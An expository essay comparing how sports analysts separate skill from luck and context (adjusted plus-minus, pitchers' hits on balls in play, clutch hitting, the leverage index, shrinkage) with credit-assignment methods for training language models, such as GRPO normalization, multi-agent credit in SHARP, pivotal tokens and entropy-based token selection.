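Soccer researchers face the same problem with players who don't have the ball. In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) valued the movements of all 22 players in 95 Japanese league matches. A model that valued each player independently rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of the off-ball situations tested. With their formulation, which treats a possession as a game between interacting players, the most common top-rated choice accounted for only 17.63%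 of situations. These more varied ratings are more believable, but they could still be wrong.

### How hard was the prompt?

Language model developers can adjust for difficulty without an expected goals model. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score, which gives success above expectation for that exact prompt. The average includes the answer being scored, much as an expected goals model can include a star's own shots, but this is harmless in GRPO because it shrinks every difference from the average by the same factor, (R − 1)/R for a group of R answers.

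Critics of GRPO often say that dividing by the group's standard deviation then distorts the correction by giving extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right, and the arithmetic for 64 answers supports this.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Division multiplies both by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.98 | −0.02 | 8.1 |
| 16 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 2.3 |
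| 32 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 2.0 |
| 63 | +0.02 | −0.98 | 8.1 |

The division raises the total weight of the prompt with one correct answer from about 6% to about 25% of the weight of the prompt with 32. With large groups, training then maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate p, so an increase from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

A developer might want this, to give more weight to rare successes on hard problems. But if the only "correct" answer of 64 is a lucky guess or a grading error, the division raises its advantage from 0.98 to 7.9. The version of GiGPO whose results appear above avoids this by leaving out the division.

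### Dividing credit among agents

Some developers train teams of agents, in which a planner might divide a task among workers. If every agent gets the team's reward, a worker that contributes nothing gets as much as the one that found the answer. This *free-riding* is similar to the problem of a weak player on a team of stars.

Shapley values would help, but *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that evaluating every combination of agents often takes too much computation. It proposes comparisons that take less computation and suit each agent's role, often using text the team has already generated. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) treats turning Shapley shares into a training signal as an open problem.

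*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a method called SHARP, in which one model plays both the planner and the workers. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: the team's result, the agent's own contribution and the validity of its tool calls. A worker's contribution is

credit = result of the run − result with that worker's part masked

The planner gets a share of the workers' average positive credit. Although the method is named after Shapley, its formula removes only one agent at a time. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one may change nothing, in which case both get zero credit, like the two passers.

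The tool reward has a different weakness. An agent that makes no calls gets zero, but if valid calls score 1, one valid call gets the full reward, even if the call is pointless. More valid calls don't raise the reward, because it is an average over the agent's calls.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four tests of search and reasoning, compared with 30.8 for the best competing team method and 27.9 for a single agent trained with GRPO. The gain over the best competing method is fairly small, and these averages don't show how much of it came from the credit formula.

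SHARP also scales each agent's rewards by that agent's own average and standard deviation. Zhang describes another method, Dr. MAS, that does the same because a shared average may not fit any of the agents well. A search agent and a coding agent may have very different typical rewards, and using one scale for both can make training unstable. Separate scales fix that mismatch, but dividing by the standard deviation can still overweight rare results.

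### Correlation or intervention?

All of the sports methods in this section rely on correlations in observational data. Coaches choose line-ups in response to circumstances, and adjusted plus-minus corrects only for the circumstances its model includes. For instance, if a coach rests his starters once a game is won, their replacements play against opponents who may have stopped trying. Some analysts still try to estimate causal effects. In NESSIS's *Oral Presentation Abstracts*, Jenkins describes doing this for tackles, using tracking data. Like any estimate from logs, the result can be biased by influences missing from the data.

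GRPO assigns credit crudely, but its average update is based on a randomized experiment. The model draws each token at random, with known probabilities that depend only on the text so far, so no hidden factor can influence the draw as it can a coach's choice.

Masking a worker is also an intervention, but on the transcript rather than the run. SHARP keeps the other agents' contributions unchanged, even though those agents might have acted differently without the worker. To measure the worker's effect on the run, the developer would have to restore the state before the worker's first action and let the other agents continue without it.

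Developers can also separate agents that always work together, which no analyst can do with A and B. With three agents, they could run all eight combinations many times each and calculate Shapley values from the results. Ten agents would require 1,024 combinations, while removing one agent at a time would require only eleven, including the full team.

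## How do analysts tell skill from luck?

Even if an analyst could separate a player perfectly from his teammates and opponents, his numbers would still include luck, such as a soft fly ball that dropped between two fielders. To find out how much of a number is luck, analysts check whether it repeats. A player who is better than others at something should also be better at it next season, or in another set of this season's games, while luck should not carry over.

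### Does the number repeat?

*Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (Albert, 2026) applies this test to batting average, the share of a hitter's at-bats (roughly, his turns at bat that don't end in a walk) that produce a hit. Batting average equals the share of at-bats in which he avoids striking out, multiplied by the share of those at-bats that become hits, which Albert calls the finishing rate. Albert compared consecutive seasons between 2004 and 2025, using hitters with at least 300 at-bats in both. The median correlation between seasons was 0.86 for avoiding strikeouts but only 0.44 for the finishing rate. It was also 0.44 for batting average, so batting average was no more repeatable than the finishing rate.

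If each season's number is a fixed skill plus fresh luck, the expected correlation between two seasons is

correlation = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Albert's estimates for 2025 show why the two rates differ so much. On the model's log-odds scale, luck has nearly the same standard deviation for avoiding strikeouts (0.114) as for finishing (0.115), but skill has a standard deviation of 0.368 for avoiding strikeouts and only 0.088 for finishing. The formula gives 0.91 for avoiding strikeouts and 0.37 for finishing, fairly close to the correlations between seasons. Turning contact into hits takes great skill, but major-league hitters differ little in this skill, and the test detects only differences.

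Players age and change teams between seasons, so some analysts split a single season instead. FanSided's *How Long Does It Take For Three Point Shooting To Stabilize?* (2014) does this for basketball's three-point shots. It uses a formula for the average correlation between halves over every way of dividing a player's shots in two. The average reached 0.7, a common threshold, after about 750 attempts, which was more than the single-season record of 678 at the time. By the formula above, 0.7 means 70% skill, although FanSided describes it as an even split between skill and noise. The even split comes at about 320 attempts.

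A player's statistics can also stay similar over time merely because the player keeps the same position. *Fractional Tackles* (2024), which uses tracking data to give American football defenders partial credit for tackles, compares the first four weeks of the 2022 season with the next five. The new metric predicted later performance better than ordinary tackle counts. The paper also repeats the comparison separately for linemen, linebackers and defensive backs, to see whether the metric stays consistent among players with similar jobs.

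### Can pitchers prevent hits?

The best-known use of the test is Voros McCracken's, in Baseball Prospectus' *Pitching and Defense: How Much Control Do Hurlers Have?* (2001). McCracken wanted to separate pitching from fielding. Fielders have almost no effect on walks, strikeouts and home runs, so he assigned those to the pitcher. For the remaining balls that batters hit, he calculated the share that became hits:

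(hits − home runs) / (batters faced − home runs − walks − strikeouts − batters hit by a pitch)

The rate of hits a pitcher allowed on balls in play hardly repeated from one year to the next. Greg Maddux had one of the best rates in baseball in 1998, one of the worst in 1999 and one of the better ones in 2000. A pitcher's own rate predicted his rate the next season less well than his teammates' rate did. McCracken also divided pitchers who were otherwise alike into those who had allowed many hits on balls in play and those who had allowed few. A year later, the two groups had rates of .292 and .291. He concluded that there is "little if any difference" between major-league pitchers in this ability. The claim was shocking because it meant that analysts could learn almost nothing about a pitcher from a large part of his record.

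Tippett (2003), in *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?*, repeated the test on 7,486 pairs of consecutive seasons going back to 1913.

| Pitcher's rate | Correlation with next season |
|---|---|
| Strikeouts | 0.73 |
| Walks | 0.66 |
| Batters hit by a pitch | 0.36 |
| Home runs | 0.29 |
| Hits on balls in play, compared with the league | 0.16 |
| Hits on balls in play, compared with his team | 0.09 |

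So McCracken was right about single seasons, but over a career some pitchers' results differ from their teammates' by more than chance would likely explain. Charlie Hough, who threw the knuckleball, a slow and erratic pitch, allowed 299 fewer hits on 11,586 balls in play than he would have at his teammates' rate. Chance alone would have kept the difference within 93 hits 95% of the time. Hough was the most extreme case, but of 351 pitchers with at least 6,000 balls in play, more than 12% had totals that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

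A skill can be real even when its correlation between seasons is low, because luck averages out over a career while skill remains. Suppose the correlation between single seasons is 0.16 and skill stays constant. The correlation between two averages of ten seasons each would then be 10 × 0.16 / (1 + 9 × 0.16), or 0.66. The lowest figure in the table may also be too low, because it compares a pitcher with his team. This comparison removes the effects of the fielders and the ballpark, but Tippett points out that it also penalizes a pitcher for having good pitchers as teammates.

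The two sides ended up close to agreement. McCracken conceded in 2002 that small differences between pitchers exist, though he still thought they rarely matter. Tippett said in a reply included in TangoTiger's *Tippett and DIPS* (2003) that his work supported McCracken on how little influence pitchers have and how random single seasons are. Piette, Braunstein and colleagues later analysed 35 seasons in *A Point-Mass Mixture Random Effects Model for Pitching Metrics* (2010), using a model in which some pitchers have exactly average ability. They estimated that about 80% of starting pitchers differ from the average on balls in play, but it was often unclear which ones. FanGraphs' *Hitting 'Em Where They Are* concludes that, knuckleballers aside, a pitcher is probably close to retirement by the time his record proves the skill. Until then, assuming that he is average gives better forecasts.

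Part of the trouble may be that the rate combines several skills. According to a later article in Baseball Prospectus, about 71% of line drives become hits, compared with 24% of ground balls and 13% of fly balls that stay in the park. A pitcher's share of ground balls is very repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between seasons. An equation that combined one season's rate with ground balls, strikeouts and walks had a correlation of 0.31 with the next season's rate, compared with 0.19 for the earlier rate alone. The equation was tested on the same seasons used to fit it, so the 0.31 is probably a little too high.

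Combining good measures doesn't always help. Piette and colleagues found plenty of signal in starting pitchers' strikeouts and walks, but very little in the ratio of the two.

### Discrimination, stability and independence

A number may fail to repeat because a season contains too much luck or because something real has changed since. Franks and colleagues measure these two things separately. *Discrimination* is the share of the differences between players within one season that is not chance:

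discrimination = 1 − (average chance variance) / (variance between players in that season)

*Stability* removes chance first and then asks how much of the remaining variation comes from the same player changing between seasons:

stability = 1 − (average variance of one player's number between seasons − chance variance) / (variance over all players and seasons − chance variance)

Both formulas depend on the chance variance, which Franks and colleagues estimate with the bootstrap. They resample each team's games many times and measure how much each player's number varies across the resamples.

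If the league average stays the same, the expected correlation between two seasons is discrimination multiplied by stability. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore mean that 60% of the differences between players are luck and players never change, or that luck plays no part and players change a lot.

The third measure, *independence*, is the share of a metric's variation that other metrics don't explain:

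independence = 1 − R²

Here R² is the share of a metric's variance that a regression on the other metrics explains, after all the metrics are transformed to a comparable scale.

Franks and colleagues calculated these measures for 70 NBA metrics and 40 from the National Hockey League (NHL), using data from 2000 onwards. Three-point percentage ranked last among the basketball metrics for both discrimination and stability, and over half of the differences in it between players within a season were due to chance. Free-throw percentage also discriminated fairly poorly within a season, but it was very stable, perhaps because teammates and tactics don't affect free throws. In hockey, plus-minus discriminated poorly because teams score so few goals.

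Totals distinguished between players better than rates did, because playing time varies so much. But totals were less stable, since an injury can halve a player's total without changing how well he plays.

Many of the metrics were also largely redundant. A single combined score (the first principal component) explained 75% of the variation in five measures of overall NBA performance, one of which was points scored, but only 51% of the variation in five defensive measures. Steals were among the most distinctive basketball statistics, with an independence of about 0.40, and takeaways in hockey reached 0.73.

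A metric may score high on discrimination and stability but low on independence. *H-VAEP and H-xT* (Broermann, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adapted VAEP to handball, where goals are plentiful. Over three seasons of the top German league, its ratings, adjusted for playing time, had a discrimination of 0.994 and a stability of 0.999, but an independence of only 0.163. They had a correlation of 0.77 with goals alone, also adjusted for playing time. The method may still divide credit within an attack better than goals do, but its player rankings add less information than their reliability suggests.

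All of these scores depend on which players the analyst compares. Blocks and rebounds discriminate very well across the NBA because tall players get more of them. They discriminate less well among centres, who are all tall, so Franks and colleagues advise a club looking for a centre to recalculate the measures for centres only. Players across a whole league can also become more alike in skill over time. Albert estimates that chance accounted for about 36% of the variation in finishing rates in the 1900s and 51% in the 2010s. Its share rose because the variance in skill halved while the amount of luck barely changed.

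### How good is a 42% shooter?

Suppose the average player makes 36% of his three-point shots, and a player takes 300 in a season. If his true ability is average, his percentage will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 300) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Suppose also that players' true abilities have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Discrimination is then 2.5² / (2.5² + 2.8²), or about 0.45, so luck accounts for about 55% of the variation between players' percentages. This is in line with what Franks and colleagues found.

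If a player makes 42% of his shots in such a season, he is 6 points above average. The best estimate of his skill keeps 45% of that difference, which gives 36 + 0.45 × 6 = 38.7%. This adjustment is called *shrinkage*. A player who finishes at 42% is more likely to be a good shooter who was lucky than a great one who wasn't, because there are many more good shooters than great ones. The adjustment gets smaller as he takes more shots.

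| Attempts | Standard deviation of luck, in points | Discrimination | Best estimate for a player who made 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 0.12 | 36.7% |
| 300 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 38.7% |
| 750 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 40.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 41.3% |

The figure for 750 attempts is close to FanSided's 0.7, so the assumed spread in ability is realistic.

Shrinkage can change players' ranking as well as the gaps between them. In an example from *Exact and efficient inference for Partial Bayes problems* (2018), David West had a higher raw three-point percentage than Stephen Curry, who is widely regarded as the best shooter in history. After shrinkage, Curry was ahead because he had taken so many shots that his own estimate hardly moved.

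Franks and colleagues shrink each season's percentage towards the player's own career average instead of the league's. They report that this improves discrimination and stability. But the gain in stability may come from the shrinkage itself, as with Jenkins's basketball ratings, so predicting shots not used to fit the model would be a better test.

Analysts can also reduce the effect of luck on the credit a player gets for each shot. The 2020 review *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* describes a method that uses the position and angle at which the ball reaches the hoop to estimate its chance of going in. The player can then get credit for that chance instead of 1 for a make or 0 for a miss, so a shot that barely rolls in counts about the same as one that barely rolls out.

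The example also helps explain a puzzle in Ed Feng's *Predictability vs skill in sports analytics* (2020). He found that last season's three-point percentage explains only 14.5% of the variance in this season's, yet skill accounted for 78% of the variance between players over six seasons. He concluded that three-point shooting is a skill but not a predictable one.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Variance explained is the square of a correlation, so 14.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.38. If each player's true ability also moves by about 1 point between seasons, stability is 1 − 1²/2.5² = 0.84, and the expected correlation between seasons is 0.45 × 0.84, which is also 0.38. The 78% is higher mainly because six seasons contain many more shots. Even someone who knew every player's true ability could explain only 45% of the variance in a season of 300 attempts each.

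### Relevance

A metric can pass all of these tests and still be useless. Franks and colleagues give the example of the postal code of a player's birthplace. It differs between players, never changes and is unrelated to any other metric, so it would score perfectly on discrimination, stability and independence. But it doesn't measure how much the player helps his team win. They therefore suggest a fourth measure, *relevance*, which could be a description of what the metric means or an estimate of how well it predicts or causes something that matters, such as wins.

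Relevance can change which of two metrics is better. Hockey analysts disagree about whether to include blocked shots in a team's count of shot attempts. Including them makes the count more reliable, but Franks and colleagues note that the count without them might predict winning better.

An unreliable metric can also be highly relevant. Nearly three-quarters of the batters a pitcher faces put the ball in play, so a small difference in how often those balls become hits can add up to many runs. Tippett estimates that Hough's ability to prevent such hits saved his teams 150 to 175 runs over his career.

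Relevance is hardest to measure when nobody knows the right answer. *Blame is easier than praise* (Bischofberger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies defending in soccer, which depends heavily on being in the right place. Virgil van Dijk came second in the vote for the world's best player in 2019, but in his domestic league that season he was only in the 11th percentile for tackles and the 19th for interceptions. The researchers used tracking data to divide the blame for dangerous passes among the defenders who should have prevented them. They tested reliability and validity separately, comparing their metrics with several imperfect standards, including outside ratings and players' market values. The new metrics' combined validity score was about one standard deviation higher than that of the best metric based on counting actions. But ratings and market values partly reflect reputation, so a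 metric can agree with them without predicting which teams will concede fewer goals.

### When the skill itself changes

A statistic can have low stability because players' skills change, not just because of luck. Kyle Lowry made 24–26% of his three-point shots in each of his first four NBA seasons, then 36–38% in every season until FanSided wrote about him in 2014. A jump that lasts for years is almost certainly a change in skill, but it still lowers the measured stability of three-point percentage. Arron Afflalo's case looks more like luck. After making 40% over his career, he made 30% in a season with 240 attempts and 42.7% the next year.

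Pitchers also change over time. Jamie Moyer was mediocre at preventing hits on balls in play for the first half of his career, then better than the league in almost every season from 1996. Tippett points out that anyone who looked only at 1999 and 2000 would have seen no skill, because those two seasons include his one bad year of that period.

Splitting each season into odd-numbered and even-numbered games helps analysts distinguish real change from luck. If a player's results in the two halves agree within each season but differ between seasons, something real has probably changed, though not necessarily his ability. For example, a player who used to create his own shots may join a team where he only has to wait in the open for a pass, and his percentage will rise although he shoots no better. FanSided therefore advises against combining attempts from before and after a change of role.

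## Should an action count more when the result hangs on it?

A single that drives in the winning run in the last inning adds about four times as much to a team's chance of winning as the same hit in the first inning. The batter did the same thing both times, so it isn't obvious that he deserves four times the credit. Developers of language models face a similar question about how much credit to give the few steps that decide whether a solution succeeds.

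### The leverage index

Baseball analysts measure how much hangs on a play with the *leverage index*, developed by Tom Tango (who also writes as TangoTiger). Unlike the NBA's Leverage Score, which rates a play after it happens, the leverage index describes the situation beforehand:

leverage index = expected swing in the chance of winning in this situation / average swing over all situations

The swing is the size of the change, whichever team it helps. Tango works through a tense example in The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations*, allowing only two kinds of play. The visitors are three runs behind in the top of the ninth, with runners on first and second and nobody out, so the home team has an 84.1% chance of winning. A single, which happens 33% of the time, lowers that to 70.1%, and an out raises it to 91.0%. The expected swing is

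0.33 × 0.140 + 0.67 × 0.069 = 0.092

The average swing is 0.0346, so the leverage index is 2.7. It rises to 2.9 when Tango includes every kind of play.

In a 2003 playoff game, the result was nearly settled by the eighth inning. The Chicago Cubs were four runs behind, with an opposing runner on second and two out, and their chance of winning was 3.3%. A single cut it to 1.7%. If singles again happen 33% of the time, an out must raise the chance by about 0.8 percentage points for the changes to average zero. The expected swing is then about 0.011 (1.1 percentage points), and the leverage index is about 0.3. Tango's full calculation gives 0.23.

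The same inning shows why fans like the statistic. The Cubs began it ahead 3–0, with a 94% chance of winning. Leverage was 0.59 with one out and the bases empty, but rose to 5.18 when the bases were loaded and the lead was down to two runs. Derrek Lee's double then cut the Cubs' chance of winning from 68% to 32%. By the last out of the inning, leverage was 0.08.

### Three values for one home run

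Win probability added already includes leverage. Analysts who want to leave it out use *context-neutral* values, which credit every home run with the average value of a home run over all situations. These values are often measured in runs, but they can also be measured in wins. A compromise is to divide each play's win probability added by the leverage index at that moment.

The table compares the three for a visiting batter in the top of the ninth, with the score tied, nobody out and the bases empty. The first two columns of values come from The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations, Part 2*, which puts the leverage index at 2.4.

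| Play | Context-neutral wins | Win probability added | Divided by leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home run | +0.123 | +0.326 | +0.136 |
| Single | +0.042 | +0.082 | +0.034 |
| Walk | +0.028 | +0.082 | +0.034 |
| Out | −0.026 | −0.063 | −0.026 |

Dividing by leverage brings the home run back close to its average value, but it doesn't remove all the context. With the bases empty, a walk is as good as a single, so both get 0.034. The single has a higher context-neutral value because it can move other runners further than a walk can.

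Regular hitters face similar leverage over a season. Baseball Prospectus found that average leverage for the first six places in the batting order ranged only from 1.002 to 1.018 in 2006. So if a hitter's win probability added is much better than his context-neutral value, it is mainly because his hits came when leverage was high.

### Do clutch hitters exist?

A *clutch hitter* hits better than usual when the game is at stake. If such players exist, their timing is a skill that a club should pay for.

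*Do Clutch Hitters Exist?* (Cramer, 1977) compared the Mills brothers' win-based ratings for 1969 and 1970 with a context-neutral measure of batting, which explained about 80% of the differences between players. Cramer treated the rest as clutch hitting and tested whether it repeated the next year. The squared correlation between seasons was 0.038 for 60 National League players and 0.055 for 62 American League players, and he concluded that clutch hitting was a matter of luck.

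Those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.2 (Cramer doesn't give the sign). With 60 players, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction, so the test couldn't distinguish a modest skill from no skill.

James (2004), in *Underestimating the Fog*, objected more generally that clutch hitting is measured as a difference between two statistics, so most of a player's skill cancels out while the luck in both remains. The test then compares two of these differences. James had used the same method to argue that individual batters don't differ in how well they handle left-handed pitchers, and later decided he was wrong. He considered clutch hitting an open question, because a test that is too weak gives random results whether or not the skill exists.

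The arithmetic supports him for small effects. Suppose a .270 hitter has 100 at-bats in clutch situations and 400 in others. From luck alone, the difference between his two averages would have a standard deviation of about 50 points (thousandths of a hit per at-bat). If players' true clutch abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between seasons is 10² / (10² + 50²), or only about 0.04.

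But a weak test can still rule out large effects. Birnbaum (2008), in *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test*, gave simulated players clutch abilities of a known size and counted how often the test detected them.

| Standard deviation of clutch ability | Simulated tests with a significant result |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 11 of 14 |
| 20 points | 12 of 28 |
| 15 points | 11 of 56 |
| 10 points | 5 of 56 |

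Birnbaum found no significant positive correlation in any of the 14 real pairs of seasons he tested. He then combined all 2,057 player comparisons and again found nothing. The combined test should almost always detect a spread of 15 points but often miss one of 10. He concludes that the spread is almost certainly below 15 points and probably below 10. With a spread of 10 points, a fairly good clutch hitter gets one extra hit per 100 clutch at-bats.

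*Clutch Hitting Revisited* (Cramer and Palmer, 2008) used 50 seasons of data on 897 batters. The squared correlation between consecutive seasons was 0.002 for clutch hitting and 0.43 for a standard measure of overall hitting. The clutch figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04, which could be more than chance with so many seasons. It might also come from flaws in the metrics, which Cramer and Palmer suspect may slightly underrate power hitters in the clutch. The blog post *clutch hitting fact or fiction* (2004) discusses a study that did find a small clutch ability, though luck had a much larger effect within a season.

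So a club should mostly ignore timing when it judges a hitter. Leverage is more useful for deciding when to use a player. In Tango's example of a tense moment, sending up a great hitter instead of an average one raises the visitors' chance of winning by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 at a typical moment. For the same reason, a manager should use his best relief pitcher when leverage is highest, even in the eighth inning, though the save statistic gives managers an incentive to keep him for the ninth.

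This use depends on a sensible definition of leverage. With the score tied, the bases loaded and nobody out in the top of the ninth, Tango's index is 2.9, while two rival measures give 8.4 and 1.04. The 8.4 is based on a perfect pitcher who allows no runs, and the 1.04 is based on exactly one run scoring. Tango criticizes both measures for leaving out the probability of those outcomes.

### Pivotal tokens

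Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early attempt to find the tokens that decide whether a language model's solution succeeds. In its example, a *pivotal token* changes the chance of success by at least 0.2. The researchers took one of GPT-4o's solutions to a MATH problem and sampled 529 completions after each token. The chance of success began at 0.31. The word "negative" made success likely, but the later token "(a" put it at risk again.

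GPT-4o gave "negative" a probability of 0.31 and "(a" a probability of 0.12. Many other tokens were much less likely than "negative" but weren't pivotal, so looking for unlikely tokens would not have isolated the pivotal ones.

Sampling hundreds of completions after every token takes a lot of compute. *Pivotal token search* instead estimates the chance of success at the start and end of a passage. If the two estimates differ enough, it splits the passage and repeats the process on each part until it reaches single tokens. If it splits passages in half and only one of 1,000 tokens matters, it finds that token in about ten splits. The basic version can miss tokens whose effects cancel, because it stops splitting a passage when the chances of success at its start and end are similar.

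The Phi-4 team used the search to make training pairs, each with a better and a worse next token following the same text. They then trained the model to prefer the better token. If they had used the whole GPT-4o solution as a good example, training would also have strongly rewarded "(a", even though that token made success less likely.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

A cheaper way to look for decisions is to see where the model is unsure what to write. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with *entropy*:

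H = −Σ p · log p

The sum covers every possible next token. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. In a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and the top fifth were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were often word endings or fragments of code.

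The researchers then trained each of three base models twice with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, once using every token and once using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores are average percent accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
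| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on only the other 80% of tokens was much less effective. In a test with a Llama model, training on the high-entropy tokens also worked better, but Wang and colleagues found this result less convincing because the model's scores were so low.

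These results are impressive, but they don't show that four-fifths of the tokens are useless. A token the model was already certain to write produces almost no update anyway, since its probability can hardly rise. Wang and colleagues think dropping low-entropy tokens helps larger models explore, which could also explain the longer responses.

Later work supports the result for mathematics but not as a general rule. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning disagree with their base models mainly where the base model's entropy is high. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduced the gain on AIME 2024. On visual reasoning, however, it found that training on high-entropy tokens worked worse than training on all tokens and only slightly better than training on randomly chosen tokens.

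*TIP* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. Training on only the 50% of tokens where the student was least certain matched or beat training on all of them on most tests, and raised one model's MATH score from 76.7 to 78.6. Training on even fewer tokens often did worse than using all of them, apparently because it dropped tokens on which the student was confident but disagreed with the teacher.

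### Which sentences change the answer?

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of whole sentences. It used one right and one wrong solution to each of ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. They compared the final answers in the two sets, counting a continuation from the second set only if its replacement sentence had a sufficiently different meaning. Without that filter, a sentence could look unimportant merely because the model kept rewording it.

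Sentences in which the model made a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier point had larger effects than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the incorrect answer, 20, until it proposed in its 13th sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. The older method didn't detect this sentence's effect because the model still had to do the conversion before it could answer correctly.

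The ranking of sentence types is tentative because the main analysis used only 20 solutions from one model. The measure also differs from a step's credit because it counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as an effect and compares a sentence only with clearly different ones. A sentence that the model almost always writes can therefore score high even though its advantage is close to zero.

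### Uncertainty about the next word

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, whereas leverage depends on how much the choice of token affects the result. The table shows three invented states, each with two possible continuations. Leverage here is the expected swing in the chance of success, not divided by an average.

| State | Probability of each choice | Chance of success after each | Entropy | Leverage |
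|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" or "thus" | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two methods, one of them flawed | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| A confident mistake | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Entropy can't distinguish the first state from the second. It is low in the third, even though the right choice there would raise the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.90. Leverage is also low there, because the model so rarely makes the right choice.

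Researchers who use entropy have repeatedly run into the first problem. *ARES* (2025) notes that the entropy of single tokens often reflects punctuation or minor words, and found that averaging over four to eight tokens identified critical points better. *TreeAdv* (2026), which starts new continuations at high-entropy tokens, keeps a list of formatting tokens to skip.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measures effects more directly, by masking a token and checking how much the model's predicted answer changes. But this keeps the later text the same, even though the model might have written something else without that token.

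Entropy still helps identify which steps matter. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* reports that 80% of low-entropy steps can be cut from solutions without a significant loss of accuracy, while cutting high-entropy or random steps severely reduces it. *TIDE* (2026) scores tokens by combining entropy with another signal. Disturbing the top-scoring 5% of tokens lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%.

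### Counting leverage twice

A correct advantage already reflects how much a step can change the result. Multiplying each step's credit by its leverage, to concentrate training on the decisions that matter, therefore counts their importance twice.

Suppose a model is equally likely to take either of two steps, one that leads to success 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so the advantages are +0.40 and −0.40. In another state, the two steps lead to success 52% and 48% of the time, so the advantages are +0.02 and −0.02. The first choice already gets 20 times as much credit as the second. Multiplying by leverage (0.40 and 0.02) changes the size of the credits to 0.16 and 0.0004, so the first choice gets 400 times as much. Getting 20 of the small choices right is worth as much as getting the large one right, but with this multiplication the 20 together would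 get only a twentieth of the credit.

Leverage weights multiply the credit for every step in a given state by the same positive number, so they would never rank a worse step above a better one there. But a language model uses the same parameters in all states, and an update that helps in one can hurt in another. Leverage weights would make training accept too many small losses for one large gain.

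The argument is weaker when the credit isn't a correct advantage. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, including tokens that make no difference to the result. The credit on those tokens is noise, and reducing it may help. This could explain part of the gain from training on high-entropy tokens. But such weights correct for bad estimates of credit, so there is less reason to use them as the estimates improve.

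### Where to spend rollouts and labels

Developers can use leverage to decide where to measure credit most carefully, without changing the credit itself. They can't run hundreds of rollouts from every state, so they can run more from the high-leverage states, just as a manager who can't use his best pitcher in every inning saves him for the high-leverage ones.

Several methods already use entropy to choose which parts of a solution to examine. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Modeling with Entropy-Driven Uncertainty*, split solutions at high-entropy tokens and continued from the two most likely choices to make training data for a process reward model. Trained on 7,500 problems, the model reached 71.1% accuracy when picking the best of eight answers to MATH problems. A Qwen reward model trained on 500,000 problems reached 71.6%. The reduction in computation is less clear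 than the reduction in problems, because the method used up to 120 samples per problem and 1.4 million training examples in total.

For agents, *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) starts extra continuations at the steps with the highest entropy, keeping the starting points at least 64 tokens apart. It doesn't use disagreement between value estimates to choose the steps, because that would require a value network, whose early errors could look like important decisions. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that the four highest-entropy tokens often fell within one short passage. Spacing them by at least 10% of the solution's length raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3, and choosing points by the entropy of whole sentences worked even better.

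A developer could combine entropy with a direct check of results. Suppose they can run 400 rollouts for a solution with 50 states. Spreading them evenly gives eight per state, and the credit for a step has a standard error of up to about 0.25. Instead, the developer could run four from each state, find the largest apparent jumps, and run the other 200 from the five states around them. With 40 new rollouts per state, the standard error for those steps falls to about 0.11. The final estimates for those steps should use only the new rollouts, because some steps will have looked important by luck. Trying unlikely alternatives at a few random low-entropy states would also be worthwhile, since neither entropy nor ordinary rollouts would reveal most confident mistakes.

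## What happens when players are judged by a statistic?

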